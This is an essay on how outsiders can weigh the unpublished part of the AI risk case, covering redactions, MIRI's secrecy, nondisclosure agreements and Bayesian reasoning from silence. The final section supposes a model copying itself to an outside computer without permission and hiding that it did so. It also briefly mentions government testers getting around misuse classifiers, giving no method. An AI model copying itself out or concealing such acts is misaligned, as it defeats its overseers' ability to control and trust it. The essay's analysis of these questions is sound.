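# Inferring the strength of the AI risk case from what goes unpublished

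## The public case for AI risk as an incomplete sample

The case for AI risk is the arguments and evidence suggesting that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly one as bad as human extinction. Researchers, companies and critics have argued over it for decades, mostly in public, and most people with an opinion formed it from what they could read. Much relevant material never reaches them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that AI developers do not disclose much of what they know about safety problems during development and their models' results on internal tests.

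The *public case* consists of the published arguments and evidence on both sides of the AI risk question. The *full case* also includes the arguments and evidence that people hold but have not published. Outsiders see only the public case, but they would like to know whether the full case is stronger or weaker.

Suppose an organisation announces that powerful AI may come soon, and its staff say that many of their reasons are secret because publishing them would help other people build such AI sooner. This explanation is coherent, since anyone who knew a short route to powerful AI and feared the result would have good cause to keep the route secret. But an organisation with poor reasons could give the same explanation, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its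 new research undisclosed. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher there, discussed the question of secret reasons in a 2019 post.

The puzzle came back in November 2026 with much more data. The AI company Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, unusual access so that it could measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers."

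Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew the natural inference that METR was implying the published argument was only the part it had permission to make, and that there was a stronger, unpublished one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz then criticized readers who had changed their minds a lot, asking why they had not already allowed for this when insiders had been saying for some time that their secret information looked grim.

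It is reasonable to infer that the hidden case for AI risk is stronger than the public one, but METR's description does not suggest that the redacted evidence is decisive. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain after seeing it.

### Filters, censored samples and hazards

A *censored sample* is a set of observations from which someone has withheld certain items, for reasons that may depend on their content. (Statisticians often use "censored" more narrowly, for values known only to lie beyond some limit.) The reasons determine whether the remaining items are representative. If a careless clerk lost every tenth page of a company's safety records, the surviving pages would still give a fair picture. If the clerk removed the failed tests, the records would make the company look safer than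 it was, and collecting more of the surviving pages would not correct this.

A *filter* is a rule, incentive or habit that decides which arguments or findings get published. Examples include Anthropic's right to redact METR's assessment, a lawyer's advice, and a researcher's habit of not writing up dull results. Several filters can apply to the same document. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that organisations without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about risks, and that very detailed disclosures could help people misuse AI. An account of how a model might assist an attack could go unpublished for either reason.

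The best-known reason for secrecy in this field is the *information hazard*. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In Bostrom's typology, a general idea can be hazardous even without detailed instructions, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to encourage others to try.

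Bostrom counts only true information as an information hazard, so a mistaken recipe for powerful AI does not qualify, however sincerely its holder fears it. An outsider who agrees that an organisation's secret reasons are an information hazard has therefore already granted that they are sound, which was the question. The outsider knows only that the organisation *believes* it holds an information hazard.

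Bostrom's category of information hazards is also broader than the everyday use of the phrase among people worried about AI. It includes the risk that a competitor will get hold of a firm's intellectual property, which may harm only the firm. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions fits both kinds of worry, because information that could accelerate other developers might be dangerous to the world, valuable to Anthropic, or both. The wording doesn't show which consideration led to the redactions.

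### Three questions inside one case

"Is the hidden case stronger?" is too coarse a question, because a secret can bear on one part of the AI risk case and leave the rest alone. It helps to separate three things an outsider wants to know:

1. How soon will powerful AI arrive, and how capable will it be?
2. How likely are such systems to cause a catastrophe?
3. How good are the safeguards?

This is close to how Bengio and colleagues organise their report, which takes capabilities, risks and risk management in turn.

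The organisation in the puzzle is withholding *capability reasoning*, meaning reasoning about how powerful AI could be built, or how soon, which might help someone build it. This reasoning is relevant to timing, and it could be entirely correct even if the organisation's views about danger were wrong. An outsider who trusts it should first revise their estimate of when powerful AI will arrive. They should revise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only if some further step links the two, for example that an earlier arrival leaves less time to work on safeguards.

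The clearest gap in the public evidence on timing is that leading companies have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Leaving those models out can change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that AI progress had made a single jump and otherwise kept its old pace. With the internal models included, the pace itself appears to have risen. The gap may well grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the participants have some feel for the incentives.

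Private evidence can also be worrying on one question and fairly reassuring on another. METR had extensive non-public data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Whether the non-public data made things look worse therefore depends on which of these questions one is asking.

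According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers may be reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. Where they withhold such results, the published evidence makes safeguards look better than they are.

Some of what goes unpublished may be reassuring, though. The same paper points out that describing internal security and monitoring can create security problems, so a company might keep a safeguard secret precisely because it works. A laboratory that finds a promising line of research to be a dead end has a commercial reason not to tell its rivals, and the dead end would have been evidence for slower progress. Bostrom describes how serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, which could keep a sceptic's careful rebuttal from the public as easily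 as a careful warning.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out both a reason to worry more and a reason to worry less about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. It added that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

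### Gaps that show and gaps that don't

Outsiders sometimes know that information is missing from the public case. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. Outsiders therefore know what the unpublished information concerns, who holds it, and some limits on its severity, because the companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

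Some gaps in the public case can be counted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that, before an earlier METR review, Anthropic gave the evaluators a version of its risk report with five passages that the public version lacked. An evaluator can also tell readers how much a gap matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with four AI companies, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Apart from those exceptions, an outsider who trusts METR can infer that the conclusions don't depend on hidden evidence, even without seeing what was redacted.

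Missing evidence is harder to account for when readers don't know it is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure for outside reviews of AI companies: no public information, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The step from no information to a bare statement is perhaps the largest for inference, even though the public learns no findings either way, because readers who know about a review can ask why no findings followed.

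A veto produces the same problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it, and that it made no redactions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't learn from it whether any company blocked other reviews under similar terms.

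Evidence that nobody has found yet belongs to neither the public case nor the full case. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks in testing does not show that the risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss faults. An outsider might learn every secret in the industry and still lack the evidence that testers missed.

### Weighing evidence by its odds

Only one piece of mathematics is needed to reason about all this. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update on the observation, multiply:

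new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way, however striking it seems.

Suppose an outsider gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI has at least doubled the speed of research at some company. The company runs one study and will publish the result whatever it is. The study has a 60% chance of finding a doubling if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. (The numbers are invented.) The study finds a doubling. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and the probability rises to about 43%.

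Now suppose that ten teams at the company ran such studies independently, and that the company publishes one study that found a doubling if it has any, and nothing otherwise. The outsider reads the same paper, but the chance of seeing such a paper is now the chance that at least one of the ten teams found a doubling. That is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or over 99.9%, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.12, and the probability rises only from 20% to 22%. The paper is weaker evidence because of how the company selected it, even if a referee who checked every line would find nothing wrong.

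A severe publication filter doesn't always weaken the evidence that gets through. Suppose the company has run one study, finds a doubling awkward, and buries nine in ten such results whether or not the claim is true. The chance that the outsider sees the paper drops to 6% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. The ratio is still 3, so the paper deserves its full original weight. A filter that looks more generous because it lets through a single favourable study can ruin that study's value as evidence.

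The same arithmetic applies to the organisation that announces it has secret reasons. An outsider has to estimate how much more likely that announcement would be if powerful AI were close than if it were not. The ratio could be close to 1 if people who join such organisations mostly believe in short timelines before they arrive. Mowshowitz's complaint is also relevant here. A reader who has already updated on insiders' warnings can't multiply by the full ratio again when a redacted report repeats them, because the warnings had already made the report much more predictable. A reader who ignored the warnings has more updating to do.

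Estimating any of these ratios requires some idea of what gets filtered out before publication, so an outsider has to begin by listing who withholds what, and why. The outsider can then ask how much evidence silence provides and how far to discount material that its holders chose to release. The next question is the one in the puzzle, whether withheld reasoning about capabilities would strengthen or weaken the case for AI risk. It makes sense to correct the estimate for what is missing only after answering these questions, and the outsider should then check the correction against secrets that have since come out.

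## Listing who withholds what, and why

For each kind of unpublished material, an outsider needs to know who holds it, why they hold it back, and whether its absence makes the case for AI risk look too strong or too weak. The motive often determines the direction of the error. AI progress looks slower than it is when a company hides a valuable breakthrough, and faster when it hides an expensive failure. Most holders never give their reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from incentives, contracts and leaks, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did explain its reasons at length.

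### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In 2018 MIRI, as the institute calls itself, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default." New results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, wrote the explanation with colleagues. The research was about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and much of it aimed to clear up confusions about basic concepts such as optimisation. MIRI gave five reasons for the policy:

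1. It was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.
2. A wider audience would get little use from its half-confused thoughts.
3. Its researchers would reach important insights sooner if they spent less time on exposition and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to outsiders.
4. Insights about alignment might lead to insights about building more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about that.
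5. Even if the worry about an idea turned out to be "paranoid or silly," it was better to do the checking before publication than before telling a colleague.

Hurry, focus and the low value of early ideas would be reasons not to publish even for a group working on harmless mathematics. Soares compared MIRI's output to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. MIRI had already published theories such as logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and observed that working AI researchers had no use for them.

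The worry about capabilities does concern danger, but MIRI said only that it could not predict where an insight would lead, not that it had found a route to powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and MIRI could safely publish an alignment insight of that sort. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering methods that can, and an alignment insight of that sort might help somebody build powerful AI years later. MIRI didn't know which sort it would find, so it preferred to wait.

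Much of the benefit MIRI described was psychological. Its researchers flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where nobody expected to share anything. A rule with this purpose has to cover harmless ideas too, because researchers need to know before they have an idea that they won't publish it.

The breadth of MIRI's policy limits what outsiders can infer from MIRI withholding a result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that MIRI withheld 95% of its dangerous results and 90% of its harmless ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 95/90, or about 1.06, in favour of a withheld result being dangerous, which hardly changes the odds. If MIRI had instead published by default and withheld only what a reviewer judged dangerous, withholding a result would be much stronger evidence that it was dangerous.

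The policy is also poor evidence that MIRI secretly knew powerful AI was close. Soares pointed out that the worry about capabilities matters less in that case. If deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, had already been on the brink of producing powerful AI in 2018, MIRI's ideas would have had no time to influence how anyone built it. The worry is most serious if other people have many years to develop the ideas. MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was close.

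MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, attract donors, and get scientific feedback from outside. Its willingness to accept these drawbacks is some evidence that it was sincere. But the loss of feedback is a reason to trust the withheld work less, since outsiders can't find the mistakes in an argument they have never seen. By MIRI's own account, the private research programme later failed.

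### What AI companies keep to themselves

AI companies hold much more evidence about current systems than any nonprofit, and their motives for withholding it are more mixed. They usually say little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that intellectual property, competition and security are legitimate reasons for this, but note that withholding the data can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The data matter for safety because developers can filter them to keep a model from learning about biological threats, for example. An outsider who can't see the data doesn't know whether the developer did this, and the answer could be reassuring or alarming.

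In many sciences, a secret result doesn't stay secret for long because somebody else finds it. But Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading AI model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few rich competitors can repeat the work, and they have the same reasons to keep quiet.

Companies also run tests that they don't publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons for holding back the results, information security and the burden on staff. A busy team may leave results unwritten whether they are good or bad. Security concerns are more likely to hold back alarming results, because a result that shows exactly how a model could help an attacker is both more alarming and more hazardous to publish than one showing that it couldn't.

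Even outside evaluators have seen little. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they rarely if ever received training data, access to a model's internal workings, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers acknowledged relying on such information for their own confidence in their safeguards. Access has since improved a little. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models.

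The same paper gives several motives for secrecy about the models that companies use internally. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, or a new training run long before the release. Disclosing that models work for long periods with little human supervision could attract regulators' attention. And if a company revealed that it was shifting much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research. A developer that sincerely feared a race could therefore have a safety reason to withhold information about its own pace, even if that information contained no technical instructions.

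*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds the fear that foreign governments may try to steal internal models. Most of these motives tend to hide fast progress or heavy reliance on AI, which makes the public evidence for short timelines look weaker than the full evidence.

Sometimes a company withholds a model and says so. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. Outsiders learned that the model existed and that Google was worried about releasing it, but they could not test it to see whether they agreed. A company may also gain some prestige from owning a model too powerful to sell.

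Delaying a document has the same effect as keeping it secret until it is published. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust over its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and a late one is missing from the public case at that point.

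In 2025 seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for releasing research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One of them could not imagine the laboratory now releasing Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

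An embargo on advances makes AI progress look slower than it is. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also relays the researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly, and work on weaknesses in its competitor OpenAI's models. Hiding the poor results makes AI look more capable than it is. Hiding the weaknesses in OpenAI's models does the same if they were failures of ability, and makes the safeguards look better if they were security flaws. So one company's review process can distort the public case in both directions, and an outsider who knew only that DeepMind had become more secretive could not tell which distortion was larger.

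By January 2026, withholding research had become widespread. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies keeping research private that they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas. MIRI expected that the longer it withheld a finding, the more likely somebody else was to make it independently. So competitors who don't publish will sometimes hold the same secret, and an outsider who adds up their secrets will count it more than once.

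Fear for their reputation can also keep companies from producing evidence at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, because they would have to disclose whatever they found. Confidential third-party review may reduce this fear, but the public would have to rely on the reviewer.

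### Contracts and governments

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays a Washington Post report that many employees at DeepMind's London laboratory signed one as a condition of their jobs. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some criticised it openly. Nobody seems sure whether Google would enforce it, or legally could. One employee thought it was meant to intimidate people even if it was unenforceable.

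This filter depends more directly on content than any other discussed here. Employees may tell the public that their company's safeguards are excellent but not that they are poor. Outsiders who hear only praise from the staff of such a company should give it little weight, because they would have heard much the same if half the staff were appalled.

A confidentiality agreement is different because it covers reassuring secrets as well as alarming ones. Companies do act on breaches, and *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reported one such case in October. What leaks despite these agreements is probably not a fair sample either, because few people would risk their job to tell a reporter that the safety tests went well. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen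 sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. That many worried sources are real evidence that worry exists, but their number doesn't show how common it is among colleagues who didn't speak to reporters.

Governments also hold unpublished evidence, some of which developers must give them by law. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to produce confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. It also describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for misuse. The testers found several ways to get around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Officials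 have reason not to publish a working attack, since others could use it, and companies would be less frank with officials who published everything.

A government might also ask a company to keep a finding quiet for national security reasons. The request could be secret too, so outsiders can't estimate how often this happens. They also can't assume that the withheld findings are all bad news, since a government might want to conceal a strong defence or a rival's slow progress as much as a dangerous capability.

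### Filters that make the case look too strong

Other filters remove reassuring arguments or give alarming ones an advantage. Someone who is already worried about AI could overlook these and conclude from the filters described so far that the truth must be worse than the public case.

The first is news value. Mills's story was a scoop because the employees were frightened. If they had found the unreleased model fairly ordinary, the story would not have been a scoop, and no reporter would have spent weeks gathering two dozen sources for it. Money may have a similar effect. MIRI expected to have more trouble finding donors once they could no longer see its work, so a group that needs donations has a reason to publish. If its donors give to reduce a danger, the group has more reason to publish evidence that the danger is large than evidence that it is small. This can happen without dishonesty,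 if researchers leave reassuring results unpublished while they work on something more urgent.

*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* observes that organisers of university clubs, retreats and workshops for newcomers want participants to go on to contribute to AI safety, and so have an incentive to worry less about whether the arguments are solid. Many organisers aren't experts in AI.

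Sceptics, meanwhile, often don't publish their reasons. A researcher who looks into AI risk and finds it implausible will usually go back to their previous work, since refuting a view that their colleagues already ignore would do little for their career. Some of their reasoning is public only because somebody asked for it. *Why AI risk might be solved*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, summarises conversations that the research group AI Impacts held with four researchers who thought AI safety would probably be solved "by default" and found the traditional arguments for AI risk relatively unconvincing. These researchers knew the field well, and one of them was the newsletter's own author.

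### Who stays for the whole argument

In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why agreement among people who know the arguments for an unusual claim can be weak evidence for it. Suppose people hear a first round of arguments, and how convincing each person finds them depends on their true strength plus a random error. Those who are unimpressed leave. The others stay, raise objections and hear a second round, and so on. After several rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because only those persuaded by the shallower ones stayed to hear them.

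The effect is worse for a long argument in which every step looks plausible. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and nine in ten of the people who reach each step accept it. About 35% of people (0.9¹⁰) then accept the whole argument. These believers can truthfully tell any sceptic that nine in ten people who considered the sceptic's objection rejected it. Sceptics are still the majority, because some people leave at every step.

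If the case were stronger, and 95% of people accepted each step instead of 90%, agreement would rise only from 90% to 95% among those who reach the last step, but from 35% to 60% among everyone who started. Learning that a randomly chosen person believes the claim therefore gives a likelihood ratio in favour of the stronger case of about 1.06 if we chose them from those at the last step, and about 1.7 if we chose them from everyone who started. So it would be useful to know how many people walked away, but hardly anyone records this.

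People who leave can give their reasons, and anyone can check them, but unimpressive criticism is weaker evidence for AI risk than it seems. A commenter on Trammell's argument described becoming more convinced of AI risk over four years, partly by reading critics who didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Trammell's process would produce such critics even if the claim were false, because someone who left at the second of ten steps never heard the other eight and can't be expected to address them.

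The best reply uses Trammell's own assumption that the believers stayed because of random errors. If so, a good new objection should persuade many of them to leave. A bad case would then lose supporters as criticism accumulated, so a group that still believed after years of serious criticism would be some evidence that the case was good. Another commenter noticed this implication but doubted that real believers behave that way. People with fringe beliefs are notoriously hard to persuade, which suggests that systematic biases led many of them to those beliefs.

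Persistent agreement is evidence only if the people who agree would have left on hearing a good objection. Outsiders can partly check this. A believer who has changed their mind on related questions, or who stood to gain from the opposite conclusion, deserves more weight than one whose friends and employer all share the belief. People can also stay without agreeing, as did the four researchers AI Impacts interviewed, who were still unconvinced by the traditional arguments.

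The most direct way to avoid the problem would be to have randomly chosen people hear the whole case, with the replies. Trammell expects that most would not be persuaded, at least where the filter has produced the agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much more modest survey of people who attended a single discussion at Harvard University. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% became more concerned and none became less so. A few experts became less concerned. The study gives a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for its result on newcomers, but that ratio measures the evidence that the event changed their views, not that the new views were correct.

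The audience was also far from random. After the event, 96% of matched respondents agreed at least somewhat that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a separate survey of Harvard undergraduates. The event can't explain all of that difference, because the audience already leaned towards agreement beforehand. People who thought the subject was silly had presumably stayed at home, which corresponds to Trammell's first round.

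His argument also applies to sceptics. People who find the first reassuring argument weak will rarely read the next five, so most people who know the detailed case *against* AI risk will accept that case.

### The list, and how to misuse it

The table below lists these filters. "Too weak" means the case for AI risk looks weaker than it would if everyone could see the missing material, and "too strong" means the opposite. The last column gives judgements about the usual direction, and individual items will differ.

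| Unpublished material | Who holds it | Main motives | How the gap makes the risk case look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early alignment research | MIRI and similar groups | Speed, focus, low value to others, fear of aiding capabilities | Unclear |
| Capability advances and internal models | AI companies | Competition, theft, fear of a race, fear of misuse | Too weak on timing |
| Failed projects and poor model performance | AI companies | Competition, embarrassment, lack of interest | Too strong on timing |
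| Training data | AI companies | Intellectual property, security, legal exposure | Unclear |
| Failed safety tests and poor governance | AI companies | Reputation, security | Too weak on safeguards |
| Details of safeguards that work | AI companies | Security | Too strong on safeguards |
| Criticism by staff | Current and former employees | Non-disparagement agreements, fear of dismissal | Too weak |
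| Reassurance from staff | Current and former employees | Confidentiality, little reason to leak | Too strong |
| Regulators' reports and security findings | Governments | National security, promises of confidentiality | Unclear |
| Objections by people who lost interest | Sceptical experts | Little reward for writing, fear for reputation | Too strong |

The rows differ greatly in importance, so counting them doesn't show which side the unpublished material favors. One internal model that can automate research might matter more than all the unwritten objections combined. The table is mainly useful as a reminder of all the filters.

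People notice the filters on what gets published that hurt their own side, and easily forget the other half. The writer Scott Alexander has remarked that both sides of a dispute can feel silenced. A reader worried about AI risk thinks of redactions, gagged employees and secret models, while a sceptical reader thinks of frightening headlines, donors and bored experts who never replied. Every filter on both lists may be real, and both readers may be reasoning carefully about each one they notice.

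Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both readers start by giving some claim about AI risk a 20% probability. The worried reader names three filters that hide evidence for the claim and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each, reaching about 46%. The sceptical reader names three that hide evidence against it and divides the odds by 1.5 for each, reaching about 7%. They have read the same publications and may agree on every fact. If each had also included the other's three filters, both would have stayed at 20%.

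A reader can avoid a one-sided list by pairing every filter that favours their view with the nearest one that opposes it. An unpublished failed safety test could be paired with a safeguard too sensitive to describe, and a gagged critic with a contented colleague who had no reason to call a reporter. The reader could also ask somebody who disagrees with them to write half the list, which would work better. Sometimes a filter has no counterpart. Non-disparagement clauses, for instance, are not matched by clauses that forbid employees to praise their company. The reader should correct for such an imbalance because it is real.

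## Reading silence

Outsiders rarely see a filter at work. They usually notice only that nobody has reported something, such as a particular danger in a new AI model, and have to decide whether the danger probably doesn't exist or people are keeping quiet about it.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the well-known slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" against critics of the Iraq war who pointed to the lack of evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, are inclined to think he was not entitled to use it.

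The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is correct if nobody has looked, but usually wrong once people have. Before a search, the probability an outsider gives to a claim should be the average of the probabilities they would give it after a find and after no find, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if finding weapons would make them more confident that Iraq had some, finding none must make them less confident. The drop may be tiny. Its size depends on how good the search was and whether the searchers would have reported a find.

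### The chance of hearing nothing

Suppose a hazard is real. Outsiders hear about it only if somebody finds it and then reports it, so the chance of a report is the chance of finding the hazard multiplied by the chance that the finder reports it. The chance of silence is whatever remains:

chance of silence if the hazard is real = 1 − (chance of finding it × chance of reporting it)

If the hazard is not real and nobody raises false alarms, silence has probability 1, so the likelihood ratio of silence equals the quantity above.

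Suppose an outsider gives the hazard a 50% probability and thinks testers would have a 0.8 chance of finding it if it were real. (All the numbers in this section's examples are invented.) If testers report 90% of what they find, the chance of silence if the hazard is real is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Silence then lowers the odds from 1:1 to 0.28:1, and the probability to about 22%. If testers report only 25% of what they find, the chance of silence is 80%, and the same silence lowers the probability only to about 44%.

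Only the product of the two chances matters, that of finding a hazard and that of reporting it. Frank companies with poor tests, which find a quarter of hazards and report 80% of those, also leave the outsider at 44%. Frank companies need better tests and secretive ones need a reason to report what they find, but an outsider can't tell from silence alone which remedy is needed.

False alarms happen. In December 2012 the website of *Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine, published an obituary of the elder George Bush while he was still alive. But a few false alarms only slightly weaken silence as evidence. If there were a 10% chance that somebody would wrongly report the hazard when it didn't exist, silence in the first example would lower the hazard's probability to 24% instead of 22%.

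The number of people looking makes much more difference, provided they are independent. Suppose ten companies would each have a 20% chance of finding and reporting the hazard if it existed. The chance that all ten would stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so complete silence lowers the probability that the hazard exists from 50% to about 10%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten have the same reason to keep quiet, such as a government request, and that otherwise each has a 40% chance of finding and reporting the hazard. Each company still has a 20% chance of reporting it overall, but the chance that all ten stay silent is now just over 50%, and their silence lowers the probability only to about 33%. An outsider who treats the ten silences as independent evidence can therefore be badly overconfident that there is no hazard.

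### When silence is bad news

When a company publishes nothing about its safety tests, what we can infer depends on whether it normally publishes good results. If it does, its silence suggests the results were bad, just as a student who phones home after every good exam result, and hasn't phoned this time, has probably not done well. If it reports only problems, its silence is reassuring in the same way as a smoke alarm's, provided the battery works.

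Suppose a company has tested a model for some dangerous ability, using a test that is always right. An outsider knows about the test and thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. The company publishes clean results 90% of the time and bad results 20% of the time. The chance of silence is then 10% if the model is safe and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so silence raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 89%.

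This depends heavily on the outsider knowing that the company ran the test. If there is only a 50% chance that it did, the chance of silence is 55% for a safe model and 90% for a dangerous one, and silence raises the probability that the model is dangerous to only 62%. With a 10% chance, it rises to only 52%. A company that understands this has a reason to keep the test secret, or never to run it.

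### "I would have heard by now"

In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty worldwide had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it by now. He was mistaken, but people often reason this way and are often right. Someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can be confident that it's still there.

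*Coverage* is the degree to which people would by now have found a fact of a given kind, if it were true, and reported it to us. Goldberg developed the idea in a 2010 book, *Relying on Others*. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, describes the book's concern with the reliability of a person's whole community, since somebody who reasons from silence is depending on other people to do the looking and the telling. Pedersen and Kallestrup list Goldberg's five conditions by name, and in plain words they come to this:

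1. *Source existence*: there are people who look into such matters and report on them.
2. *Reliable coverage*: those people would find the fact and report it.
3. *Sufficient interval*: they have had enough time to do so.
4. *Silence*: no report has in fact reached the person.
5. *Receptivity*: if there had been a report, the person would have come across it.

When all five hold, Goldberg thinks a true belief based on silence can count as knowledge. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that in areas with very good coverage, someone who lacks evidence good enough to justify believing a claim thereby has evidence good enough to justify disbelieving it. Coverage meets this standard only if, for a high proportion of claims in the area, a person who relies on the source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. Testers who find 80% of hazards and report 90% of those would miss that standard,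 because outsiders would never hear of 28% of the real hazards.

Suppose that no company has reported one of its models copying itself to an outside computer without permission. An outsider who wants to conclude that this has never happened can check that conclusion against Goldberg's conditions.

Companies, METR and some government testers look for this sort of behaviour, but a company's safety team, unlike a newspaper, doesn't exist to report what it finds. Confidentiality agreements may bind the people best placed to notice the copying, and their findings may go only to a regulator.

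In his newspaper article, Goldberg describes reliable coverage as the assumption that the facts are readily observable and that reporters are competent and would succeed in publishing what they find. He contrasts the Eiffel Tower with conditions in a local prison, which the reader's usual news outlets might never report. An unauthorised copy of a model is more like the prison, and a model capable enough to copy itself may also be able to hide that it did.

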